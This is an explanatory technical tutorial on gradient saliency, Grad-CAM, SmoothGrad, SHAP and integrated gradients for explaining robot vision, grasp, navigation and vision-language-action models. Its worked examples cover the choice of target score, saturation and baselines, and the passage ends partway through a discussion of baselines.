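# Gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and SHAP for explaining robot vision models

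## What an attribution map shows and which robot models it explains

An attribution map is a picture that scores each part of an input image by how much it contributed to one output of a model. Researchers first built these maps for image classifiers, which name the object in a photograph. Roboticists now apply them to networks that turn camera images into detections, grasps and movements. Three of the best-known methods are gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and SHAP. SHAP is a family of methods based on the Shapley value from game theory.

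Suppose a robot arm is told to pick up the white mug, but its gripper closes on a grey cup next to it. The engineer has the camera frame, the instruction and the commanded motion, but several explanations fit all three. The grey cup's handle may trigger the same internal response as the mug's. A shadow may have influenced the choice. Or the model may steer towards the spot on the table where the target stood in most of its training demonstrations, regardless of what is there now. An attribution map for the commanded motion should help the engineer choose among these explanations, because it scores the handle, the shadow and the table separately.

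*What Matters, When?* (2026), a study of policies (models that map a robot's observations to its actions) that learn by imitation, notes that extra look-alike objects can substantially lower success without changing the task or the robot's mechanics. The success rate alone cannot show whether a policy has lost the skill or is applying it to the wrong object. Some evaluations record this difference. The grading instructions in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), for example, list contact with an object other than the target as a separate kind of failure, even when the grip is poor. The engineer then knows what happened, but not which part of the image caused it.

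Sometimes there is no failure to inspect. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) describes a robot that handles fragile glassware with a high success rate in training. Its grasps may follow the position and shape of each glass, or a support fixture or lighting condition that happened to accompany the glasses. The success rate is the same in either case until the fixture or lighting changes.

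### What the scores mean

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) formally define an attribution method as one that assigns each network input a contribution to one chosen output. These contributions, arranged in the shape of the image, form the attribution map. Software usually draws it as a heat map, with red for parts of the image that raise the output and blue for parts that lower it.

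The target score is the chosen output, or any other single number computed from the outputs. The motion towards the grey cup and the motion the arm should have made towards the mug are different target scores, so they have different maps even though the model and the image are the same.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a method must divide one prediction among many unknown contribution scores, that infinitely many divisions are possible, and that "importance" has no rigorous mathematical definition that would single one out. Each method therefore adds assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys 105 works and concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a heat map is meaningful only together with the assumptions behind it.

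Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attribution from related concepts. They use interpretability to mean how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. Explanation is a broad category that includes rules, examples and "what if" cases, whereas attribution only divides up credit for a single prediction. Attribution also differs from causal analysis, which examines how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. A high score on the shadow gives the engineer a reason to remove it and run the arm again, but does not establish that the arm would then reach for the mug. A map can also look convincing and still reflect the model badly, so its faithfulness, or how well it reflects what the output depends on, needs separate tests.

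### From pixels to an output

A camera image reaches the network as an array of numbers. In the usual 8-bit format, a greyscale image is a grid of intensities from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels therefore holds 921,600 numbers. Each number means little by itself, so some methods score larger units, such as cells of a coarse grid or whole regions.

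A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter, or channel, produces a grid of activations called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Each later layer applies its filters to the previous layer's feature maps. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures and late ones to object parts, while the grids become coarser. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail, because the fully connected layers that often follow discard spatial information. In VGG, one of the classifiers they use, the last convolutional layer's grid has 14 by 14 cells, spaced 16 pixels apart for an image 224 pixels wide.

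Many current robot models use a vision transformer instead. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the architecture behind language models, can classify images well when it receives them as a sequence of patches. With the typical sizes given in *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), the network cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, flattens each square and maps it linearly to one vector, called a patch token.

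Transformer layers exchange information among tokens by attention. Each token receives a weighted sum of vectors that the layer computes from the tokens. The weights are positive, add up to 1, and depend on how well pairs of tokens match. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own weights. After a few layers, a patch token carries information from well outside its own square. Its position on the grid is then only a rough guide to where its content came from, which limits how precisely a map that scores tokens from late layers can locate that content in the image.

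A classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. One class's probability can therefore rise only because another class's logit has fallen, which is a common reason for explaining the logit instead of the probability.

The derivative of a score with respect to one pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes, and the gradient collects these derivatives for all pixels. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule backward from the output through the layers, so one backward pass covers every pixel. Training uses the same procedure to determine how to adjust the network's weights. Attribution methods keep the weights fixed and take the derivative with respect to the image or the activations of some layer.

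### Three questions that a map may answer

Heat maps from different methods measure different things, but they look alike, so readers can easily take them all to show "what mattered".

Gradient saliency shows which pixels would change the target score most if they became slightly brighter or darker. *See like a Robot* (2026) applies it to a robot model that receives colour values and 3D coordinates for each pixel. The analysis takes gradients of the predicted motion of the robot's hand over the next 25 steps with respect to both inputs. Sensitivity to the coordinates concentrated on the target object, while sensitivity to colour spread more widely over the scene.

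Grad-CAM weights a layer's feature maps by their averaged gradients and adds them up. The sum is high in the cells where evidence for the target score lies. In the wrong-cup example, it might highlight the whole grey cup without showing whether the rim or the handle was responsible. The map can also change depending on which layer the engineer picks.

Shapley values explain the difference between a model's score on an input and its score on a baseline, the input content that stands for "feature absent", such as grey, blur or a mean image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain that such a comparison is hard to avoid because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. For object recognition, they treat a black image as the natural baseline. The Shapley value of a feature is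 its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the features can be added to the baseline. If the score for reaching towards the grey cup is high on the real frame and low on a blurred one, Shapley values divide that difference among the cup, the shadow and the table. A grey baseline may well give a different total to divide.

Ancona and colleagues use an example without a neural network to separate the gradient question from the baseline question. Someone's capital in ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns more in the second investment. But if the person put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, then against a baseline of zero, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000. The ranking has reversed, and both rankings are correct.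 An engineer who wants to know what small change to the scene would shift the arm is asking the gradient question. Most people who ask what the arm "relied on" seem to mean something closer to the baseline question, but they may be looking at a map that answers the gradient question.

All three methods began outside robotics. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced gradient saliency for deep image classifiers, and credits a similar technique that Baehrens and colleagues applied to Bayesian classification in 2010. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, which generalizes class activation mapping, a method that worked only on networks with a particular final structure. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. It cites three earlier methods that explained models with Shapley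 values. Its contribution was to show that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, and that only the Shapley values meet a short list of requirements for explanations of that form.

### A grasp score with two pieces of evidence

A function small enough to work through by hand makes the methods easier to compare. Let a grasp score be

f(a, b) = min(1, a + b),

where a is the strength of the evidence from a mug's handle and b the strength of the evidence from its shadow. In the image at hand a = 1 and b = 0.5, and the baseline is (0, 0), with neither handle nor shadow present. The score adds the evidence and stops at 1.

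On the actual image the sum is 1.5, so the score is 1, and at the baseline the score is 0. The score would still be 1 with the handle alone, but 0.5 with the shadow alone. A gripper needs the handle, while the shadow is a nuisance region, a part of the image that the task does not require.

The form comes from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* illustrates saturation with a tiny network whose output stops rising once the sum of its two inputs reaches 1. Both inputs are 1 in the paper's illustration, but unequal values make it possible to see how a method ranks them.

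Even when the function is fully known, people can disagree about how much credit the shadow deserves. Removing the shadow from this image would not change the score, but in an image where the handle is out of sight, the shadow alone would produce half the maximum score.

### The robot models

A **detector** outputs a box around each object it finds, typically as four numbers for position and size, with a score for each class. Some detectors first propose promising regions and then classify them. Others, such as YOLO, predict boxes for all cells of a coarse grid in one pass. A robot whose software has separate stages may choose the wrong cup because of a single box that labels the grey cup "mug", and the score of that box is then what needs explaining.

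A **grasp network** takes a colour or depth image and scores candidate grasps, each with a position, an angle and sometimes a gripper width. The robot executes one of the highest-scoring grasps. The function f above is a highly simplified version of such a score.

A **navigation policy** takes camera frames and a goal, which may be a written route instruction, and outputs a movement such as a turn, a step or a velocity. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) attributes such a model's actions to image regions and to words in the instruction, and includes runs on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot.

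A **vision-language-action (VLA) model** is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers make one by taking a vision-language model already trained on web data and training it further to output actions (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). In their survey, Kadam and Parsa write the policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), where the observation oₜ consists of one or more camera images, the instruction and the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, and Aₜ is an action chunk, the sequence of future actions output in one query. Chunks are now standard in manipulation, but most navigation VLAs still predict one step at a time. Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, which is much of the reason to find out what these models depend on.

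Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and a newer group has under one billion. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) covers most of the range by studying five VLAs alongside ACT, an 80-million-parameter policy without language input. For attribution, how a model produces its actions matters more than its size. Some VLAs emit actions as discrete tokens, each with a logit. Others output continuous numbers, either directly or by refining random noise into an action chunk over several steps, as diffusion and flow-matching decoders do. A chunk of 50 steps for seven joints contains 350 numbers, with no obvious single number to explain.

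Evo-1, the flow-matching VLA that Agrawal and colleagues examine, represents each camera view as a 16 by 16 grid of patch tokens. An attribution map over those tokens therefore has only 256 values per camera, even if it looks smooth when enlarged to the size of the photograph.

### Gaze maps and attention weights

Attribution maps are easy to confuse with the "saliency maps" of vision science. Those usually mark where people look first in a picture, and researchers check them against eye-tracker recordings. A bright logo on the table may draw every viewer's eye but have no effect on the robot's arm. An attribution map is specific to one model and one target score, so two policies that receive the same frame can have quite different maps.

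Raw attention weights cause more confusion, partly because of their name. They measure how strongly one token draws on another in one head of one layer, but not what the second token's vector contains or how later layers use it. *AimBot* (2025) shows heat maps for the VLA model OpenVLA-OFT that sum the attention from the action tokens to the image patches in the eleventh head of the first layer. The maps are enlarged to image size, as Grad-CAM maps usually are, and look similar, but they are computed without a gradient or a target score. *LaST-R1* (2026) mixes the two terms when it reports using Grad-CAM to visualize the attention weights from action tokens to visual tokens. That wording does not make clear which quantity the colours represent.

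Attention can still be used in an attribution map. Agrawal and colleagues note that other researchers have criticized raw attention as an unreliable proxy for importance. Their method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of a target score with respect to that weight and keeps only the positive products. The resulting map depends on both the action the model produced and how its layers passed information along.

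## Choosing the output to explain

Gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and SHAP all explain a single number, the target score. Backpropagation starts from this number, and Shapley values divide up a change in it. For an image classifier, the natural choice is the score of the predicted class. A robot policy, however, usually outputs many numbers at once. For instance, each action chunk of the VLA model in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) has room for 1,800 values. Each of two arms takes up 26 values at each of 30 time steps: seven joint targets, six values for movement and rotation, one for the gripper and twelve for the joints of the hand. Another eight values per step move the base, torso and head.

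Someone who wants to explain what the robot did has to pick one of the model's outputs or combine several, and the map can change completely with that choice.

### Class scores, boxes and grasps

Explaining a class's logit instead of its probability keeps the other classes out of the map. However, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the image to every logit can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing the classifier's loss. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an altered classifier whose probabilities stay the same but whose logit-based Grad-CAM maps, which should locate a soccer ball, change radically.

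*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) shows that this change does not affect maps computed from probabilities. However, those maps fade as the classifier becomes confident. With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference z₁ − z₂, and at p = 0.99 that factor is about 0.01. Using the logit difference avoids both problems, because the added function cancels and the gradient is not multiplied by p(1 − p). It requires a second class to compare with.

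Discrete action tokens can be treated like classes. *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) explains the token the policy selected and holds that selection fixed while computing the gradient.

With a detector, the engineer first has to pick a box. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) explains a detection's class score and each of its four box coordinates separately. In its examples, the class score depended mainly on the centre of the object, and the coordinates on its extent. If the box around the grey cup fits well but is labelled "mug", the class score is the output to explain.

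A map computed for one detected box may still highlight other objects. When Zhao and Chan applied Grad-CAM to the class score of one detected person, the map highlighted all the people in the picture, because Grad-CAM averages gradients over all positions and so discards information about where that person stood. The meaning of a positive score for a box coordinate depends on how the detector encodes that coordinate. In FCOS, one of the detectors in the study, a larger coordinate value means a larger box, so a positive score marks a region that pushes an edge outward. If a detector instead gives the left edge as a pixel position measured from the left of the image, a positive score marks a region that pushes that edge inward.

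Methods that only query the model also need a target score. D-RISE covers random parts of the image and compares the resulting detections with the one the user selected. According to *ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025), D-RISE's similarity score combines the overlap of the boxes, the similarity of their class scores, and objectness, the detector's confidence that a box contains any object. The map therefore cannot separate evidence for the label from evidence for the location.

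For a grasp network, the obvious target is the quality score of the grasp that the robot executed. The resulting map helps explain why the network rated that grasp highly. Explaining the gripper's angle or width requires using the network's angle or width output as the target.

### One action component or the whole action

Suppose a mobile robot's policy outputs a forward speed and a turning rate, with left turns positive. On the current frame the action is (0.6, −0.2), so the robot drives forward and turns slightly right. Two image regions, A and B, affect this action. Making the content of region A slightly stronger raises the forward speed at a rate of 0.5 and does not change the turning rate, so the action's derivatives with respect to A are (0.5, 0). For region B they are (0.1, 0.9).

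A has the larger attribution when the output explained is "forward" (0.5, against 0.1 for B), but B has the larger one when it is "turn" (0.9, against 0 for A). The positive sign of B's 0.9 means that B pushes the robot to the left, against the right turn it is making.

To cover both components in one map, the engineer could explain the squared norm, which is the sum of the squared components. By the chain rule, each derivative then counts with twice the current value of its component:

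A: 2(0.6)(0.5) + 2(−0.2)(0) = 0.6

B: 2(0.6)(0.1) + 2(−0.2)(0.9) = −0.24

B's score is negative because strengthening B would straighten the robot's path and make the action smaller overall. Grad-CAM and several other methods discard negative values, so B would vanish from the map even though it is the only region that affects the steering.

The squared norm also adds quantities with different units. If the turning rate is in radians per second and the engineer converts it to degrees, B's score goes from −0.24 to about −1,180, while A's stays at 0.6. Normalizing the outputs removes the units, but how much a turn counts relative to forward motion then depends on the statistics of the training data. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) recommends explanations that keep the unit of the prediction, so that a region contributes, say, 0.2 metres per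 second. This requires the components in the target to share a unit and the method's contributions to add up to the explained value.

### Three published targets for whole actions

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DynaFLIP*, compare image encoders for robots, partly by means of Grad-CAM maps. Their target is the negative mean squared error between the predicted action a and the demonstrated action a*, where d is the number of components:

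s = −(1/d) Σᵢ (aᵢ − aᵢ*)²

A region scores high if strengthening it would bring the action closer to the demonstration. If the demonstrator in the example drove (0.6, 0.1), the policy's speed is right and its turn is off by 0.3, so A scores 0 and B scores 0.27. This target explains the action's accuracy more than the action itself. It also requires a demonstrated action for the frame, which an engineer rarely has after a failure in the field.

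Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, which adjusts a VLA's internal activations while it runs, need no demonstration. They average the K actions in the chunk and project the average on its own direction:

u = (1/K) Σₖ aₖ

s = u · sg(u / (‖u‖ + ε))

Here sg, for "stop-gradient", makes the software treat the direction as a constant, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Zhao and colleagues fix the direction so that the gradient measures support for the action the policy selected. For a gradient map, fixing the direction makes almost no difference, since the gradient of the length ‖u‖ already points along u. For a single action, the scores also have the same proportions as with the squared norm (0.47 for A and −0.19 for B in the example).

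The fixed direction does matter for Shapley values and other methods that make large changes to the image. If covering a region reverses the robot's motion, the length of the action stays the same but the projection changes sign. The engineer has to store the direction from the original image, because the formula as written recomputes it for every altered image. Averaging over a chunk can also hide motion, because a movement to the left and an equal movement back cancel.

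The third target is for policies that refine random noise into an action chunk. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the procedure for the VLA model GR00T N1.5. It starts from a chunk of pure noise and updates it K times, each time adding 1/K of the network's output for the current chunk and scene. In GRAF-VLA, Agrawal and colleagues explain the sum of the squared outputs over all T steps:

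s = Σₜ ‖f(Zₜ, C, t)‖²

Zₜ is the partly denoised chunk at step t, C contains the tokens for the images, the instruction and the robot's state, and f is the output of the action head. The method stops gradients from flowing between successive steps. One backward pass then gives the same result as summing T separate passes, but it misses any influence the image has on later steps through the chunk.

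The chain rule weights each derivative by the current output. Early outputs may still be largely noise, so the map depends partly on the random starting point. Agrawal and colleagues use the same starting noise for all the conditions they compare. Anyone who reuses the target should also check what f returns, because in GR00T N1.5 the network outputs a change to the chunk, and squaring that change is different from squaring the chunk.

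If the target covers the whole action chunk, the explanation may partly reflect movements the robot never makes. The policy in the GRAF-VLA experiments predicts 50 actions at a time, but on one of the two benchmarks the robot executes only the first 15 before the policy predicts a new chunk.

### Blank maps

The gradient of the squared norm is

∇‖a‖² = 2 Σᵢ aᵢ ∇aᵢ.

If the robot stands still, every aᵢ is 0 and so is the gradient, however strongly the image affects the action. A robot that stops because someone steps into a doorway therefore has a blank map just when an operator would want an explanation. The STAR target has the same problem, since an action of zero has no direction. If the outputs are normalized, the problem occurs instead at the action whose normalized value is zero, which may be the average action in the training data. GRAF-VLA's sum will rarely have a gradient of exactly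 zero, because the chunks at intermediate steps are not zero even if the final one is.

For the squared-error target the gradient is

∇s = −(2/d) Σᵢ (aᵢ − aᵢ*) ∇aᵢ,

which is zero everywhere if the prediction is exact. If the prediction is nearly exact, the map depends on which component happens to be slightly off. Software that stretches every map to the full colour range makes this remainder look as strong as any other result. That is awkward for comparing encoders, because the maps of the most accurate policies carry the least information about their actions. When all scores are zero, *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* displays a zero map, which at least makes the problem visible.

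*What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) avoids both problems by measuring sensitivity without multiplying it by the action or the error. It studies policies that predict future images along with actions, and it treats translation, rotation and gripper outputs separately. For each group, it multiplies the outputs by random signs, adds them up, takes the gradient of the sum, and repeats this 8 or 16 times. The root mean square of the gradients estimates how strongly a region affects the group as a whole. The gradients are computed through all ten denoising steps, with the noise held fixed.

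For the two-component action, this measure is 0.35 for A and 0.64 for B. These values would be the same for a robot at rest with the same derivatives. The measure has no sign, so it doesn't show whether B pushes left or right.

| Target score | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Turning rate | 0 | 0.9 |
| Squared norm | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| Projection on the action's own direction | 0.47 | −0.19 |
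| Negative squared error, demonstration (0.6, 0.1) | 0 | 0.27 |
| Root-mean-square sensitivity | 0.35 | 0.64 |

### Why left and not right?

Someone who asks why a robot turned left often wants to know why it did not turn right. If the policy chooses among discrete actions, the logit difference z_left − z_right is a suitable target for this question. Evidence that supports both turns equally, such as a wall straight ahead, cancels out in the difference, whereas a map for the left logit alone might highlight mostly the wall.

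Continuous actions allow a similar comparison. Let g be the motion towards the grey cup and m the motion the arm should have made towards the mug. The target can then be how much closer the policy's action a is to g than to m:

s = ‖a − m‖² − ‖a − g‖² = 2a · (g − m) + constant

The squared terms in *a* cancel, so the gradient no longer depends on the size of the action or the error. As long as *g* and *m* differ, it does not vanish just because the robot stands still or the prediction is exact. For the mobile robot, asking why (0.6, −0.2) rather than (0.6, 0.2) gives A a score of 0 and B a score of −0.72, so B is evidence against the right turn.

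Letzgus and colleagues argue that a question about a continuous output should always name a reference value, and illustrate this with an auction. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the higher bid sets the price. Relative to a price of zero, their Shapley values are 650 and 450, so both bidders seem to contribute. But if the seller would not accept less than 1,000, the quantity of interest is the 100 above that minimum, and only the first bidder contributes to it.

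Subtracting 1,000 from the output does not produce this answer, because a constant disappears from the gradient and cancels in every marginal contribution that a Shapley value averages. Letzgus and colleagues discuss choosing a new baseline at which the output equals the reference value, or clipping the output, here to max(0, price − 1,000). An engineer who asks why a robot drives at 0.6 metres per second instead of its usual 0.4 faces the same choice.

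Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *NavBind*, build contrastive tests for navigation VLAs from 3,252 situations at forks in a route. The camera view and the history stay the same, while two instructions call for different branches. For policies that output chunks, the target score is the mean log-probability of a reference sequence of action tokens y₁, …, y_N:

Q = (1/N) Σₖ log p(yₖ | instruction, history, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

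Scoring the same sequence under both instructions isolates the effect of the wording. The study's gradient maps instead pair each instruction with its own reference sequence, so a difference between two maps could come from the instruction or the sequence.

The result also depends on which alternative action is used for comparison. For StreamVLN, one of the four models, the matching instruction raised the mean log-probability of the reference actions by 1.01 when the choice was between left and right, and by 0.74 when it was between forward and left.

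### What to report about the target

A reader cannot interpret an attribution map without knowing its target score. A report should therefore state:

- the formula, and the box, token or action components it uses
- which steps of an action chunk it covers, and how many of them the robot executed
- the units, the normalization and the direction that counts as positive
- any demonstrated action, alternative action or reference value in the comparison, and where it came from
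- for denoising policies, the noise seed, the number of steps and whether gradients pass from one step to the next
- whether the map leaves out negative scores or shows only magnitudes
- the value of the target on this image and the largest attribution score before rescaling, so that a nearly blank map is recognizable as one

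## Gradient saliency and integrated gradients

The gradient of the chosen target score with respect to the image is the attribution map that takes the least computation. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with a linear score, s = w · x + b, where x is the image as a list of pixel values. The size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. Near a given image, a deep network's score is also approximately linear, although the network as a whole is far from linear. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score at that image.

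### Computing a saliency map

1. Run the model on the camera frame with its weights fixed, and keep the activations of every layer (the forward pass).
2. Compute the target score from the output, for instance the turning rate or the logit of the selected action token.
3. Backpropagate from that score to the image (the backward pass). This gives one derivative for each pixel and colour channel.
4. Reduce the three colour values at each pixel to one. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value, so derivatives of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 for red, green and blue become 0.5.
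5. Convert the values to brightness or colour and lay them over the frame.

Display choices can greatly change the impression a saliency map gives. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, report that a few pixels usually have much larger derivatives than the rest, and that the map may look almost black unless the software caps values at about the 99th percentile. They also found absolute values clearer for photographs, possibly because the sign depends on context. For example, a ball has negative derivatives if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background. For a robot, though, a map of absolute values no longer shows whether changing a pixel would speed the robot up or slow it down.

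Each value describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to one pixel, not the effect of removing the grey cup. Simonyan and colleagues expected the most sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and used this to locate objects without training on bounding boxes. In a 2013 localization challenge, colour segmentation started from their maps had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained for localization. Sensitivity was therefore clearly but only loosely related to object position.

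Gradient values also depend on the units of the input. Rescaling pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies every derivative by 255. For a model that takes colour and depth, one derivative is per unit of brightness and the other is per metre, so comparing their sizes requires deciding what change in brightness is equivalent to a one-metre change in depth.

### Why the raw map looks noisy

Raw saliency maps tend to have bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives at one pixel while adding very slight noise to a photograph. The image looked the same to a person and the classifier still labelled it correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated strongly.

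A made-up score shows how this can happen. Let u and v be the brightness of two pixels, from 0 to 1, and let

s = u + 0.02 sin(100v).

Raising u from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1, while changing v moves it at most 0.02 from its middle value. But at v = 0, the derivative is 1 for u and 0.02 × 100 × cos(0) = 2 for v. The saliency map makes v look twice as important as u because a derivative measures steepness, and the ripple in v is steep but tiny.

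*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves more generally that taking the gradient acts as a high-pass filter, which amplifies the features to which the model responds at high frequency. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) relates the noise to the network's reliance on high-frequency information. Part of the cause is the ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its sharp bend at zero makes the gradient jump, and the study found that gradient maps contained higher frequencies on average as a smooth activation function came closer to a ReLU.

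Researchers disagree about whether to call this noise. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that it is essentially meaningless local variation, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether it encodes real features of the model. The derivative of 2 in the example is correct. It would matter to someone worried about tiny, deliberate changes to the image, but not to someone who wants to know whether a shadow affected the grasp.

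### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues' remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²).

Here M(x) is the ordinary map for image x, n is the number of noisy copies, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel. *SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* (2017) found that noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range worked best in its examples, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 copies. These results were judged by eye because there was no ground truth for what the classifier relied on. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 20 copies and σ = 0.1 for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

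In the two-pixel example, SmoothGrad leaves the derivative for u at 1. For v, the average over many copies is 2 exp(−(100σ)²/2), which is 1.21 at σ = 0.01 and 0.27 at σ = 0.02. Raising the noise from 1% to 2% of the brightness range therefore reverses the ranking of the two pixels. σ sets how large a change counts as "small", so a map reported without its σ is hard to interpret. *On Spectral Properties* proves that SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant that averages squared gradients, can also give contradictory attributions when its settings change.

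### Saturation

The gradient can miss inputs that matter even when the score has no ripples. Suppose the grasp score is f(a, b) = min(1, a + b), with a = 1 for the handle and b = 0.5 for the shadow. The sum is 1.5, so small changes to either input leave the score at 1, and the gradient is (0, 0). The saliency map is blank, even though removing both the handle and the shadow would drop the score to 0.

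SmoothGrad barely helps. With σ = 0.2, the noise brings the sum below 1 in about 4% of the copies, where both derivatives are 1. The averaged map is about (0.04, 0.04), which is faint and does not distinguish the handle from the shadow.

Real networks saturate too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled photographs between black and full intensity and recorded the output of an Inception image classifier. For most images, the softmax score levelled off by 20% of full intensity. The logits did too, so the softmax was not the only cause. The study suggests that gradients of important features shrink once the network has learned those features well, which would make saliency least informative about them. Saliency has the same problem when a policy's speed output has reached its upper limit.

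**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel, xᵢ · ∂s/∂xᵢ. For a linear score without a constant term, these products are the terms that add up to the score. More generally, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains, they are a first-order estimate of the effect of setting each input to zero. With weaker evidence of a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, the products are 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to the grasp score of 0.6. At (1, 0.5), both derivatives are zero, so both products are zero and the map is still blank.

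The multiplication also adds structure from the photograph to the map. If black has the value 0, a black object gets no attribution however much the model depends on it, and a sharp edge in the image can produce a sharp edge in the map even where the gradient has none. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) recommends computing maps with and without the multiplier to see how much of the structure comes from the image.

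### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve the saturation problem by collecting gradients along the way from a baseline x′ to the image x. Their method, integrated gradients, gives pixel i the attribution

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

At α = 0 the input is the baseline and at α = 1 it is the actual image. With a black baseline, the images in between are dimmed copies of the scene. The attributions satisfy the completeness axiom:

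Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = s(x) − s(x′).

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slope of the score along a path gives the total change in the score. It also rules out the failure above, because if the image and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature's attribution must equal the entire difference in score.

For the grasp score with baseline (0, 0), the calculation is short:

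1. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) consists of the points (α, 0.5α), where the sum of the evidence is 1.5α.
2. The sum reaches 1 at α = 2/3. Before that point both derivatives are 1, and after it both are 0.
3. The integral of each derivative is therefore 2/3.
4. The handle receives 1 × 2/3 = 2/3, and the shadow 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3.
5. The attributions add up to 1, which equals f(1, 0.5) − f(0, 0).

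Shapley values divide the same total differently, into 3/4 and 1/4.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. With m = 4 (α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), only the first two points have a non-zero gradient, and the attributions are 0.5 and 0.25, which total 0.75 instead of 1. With m = 20, they are 0.65 and 0.325, which total 0.975. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise comparing the total with the difference in scores and adding steps if they don't match. This check takes one line of code, but it only tests the arithmetic, not whether the baseline makes sense.

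Completeness also helps when a robot stands still and the gradient of its action's squared norm gives a blank map. Integrated gradients must add up to minus the squared norm of the robot's action on the baseline image, so their map cannot be blank if the robot would move on that image. A person in the doorway could then receive a negative score for stopping the robot.

The argument for the straight path comes from work in economics on a similar problem, how to share the cost of a project. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Friedman that only methods based on paths satisfy completeness and three other axioms: equal functions get equal attributions, irrelevant inputs get zero, and attributions for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their attributions. Among single paths, only the straight one always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Sarpong and Commey report that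 in 2025 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn found three more sets of axioms that lead to the same method. They add that each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions. The axioms also don't determine which baseline to use.

### The baseline and the input shift

Changing the baseline in the grasp example changes the attributions. If the baseline is (0, 0.5), a scene with the shadow but no handle, the handle receives 0.5 and the shadow 0. If it is (0.5, 0.5), similar to a mid-grey image, the score is 1 along the whole path, so both receive 0. With a black baseline, the black parts of a gripper or mug always receive 0 because they do not differ from the baseline.

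Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, show that even changing how the software encodes pixels can alter a saliency map. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. A neuron in the first layer computes w · x + b, so if every input shifts by m, changing b to b − w · m cancels the shift. The two networks differ only in these constants and give the same outputs and gradients for every digit.

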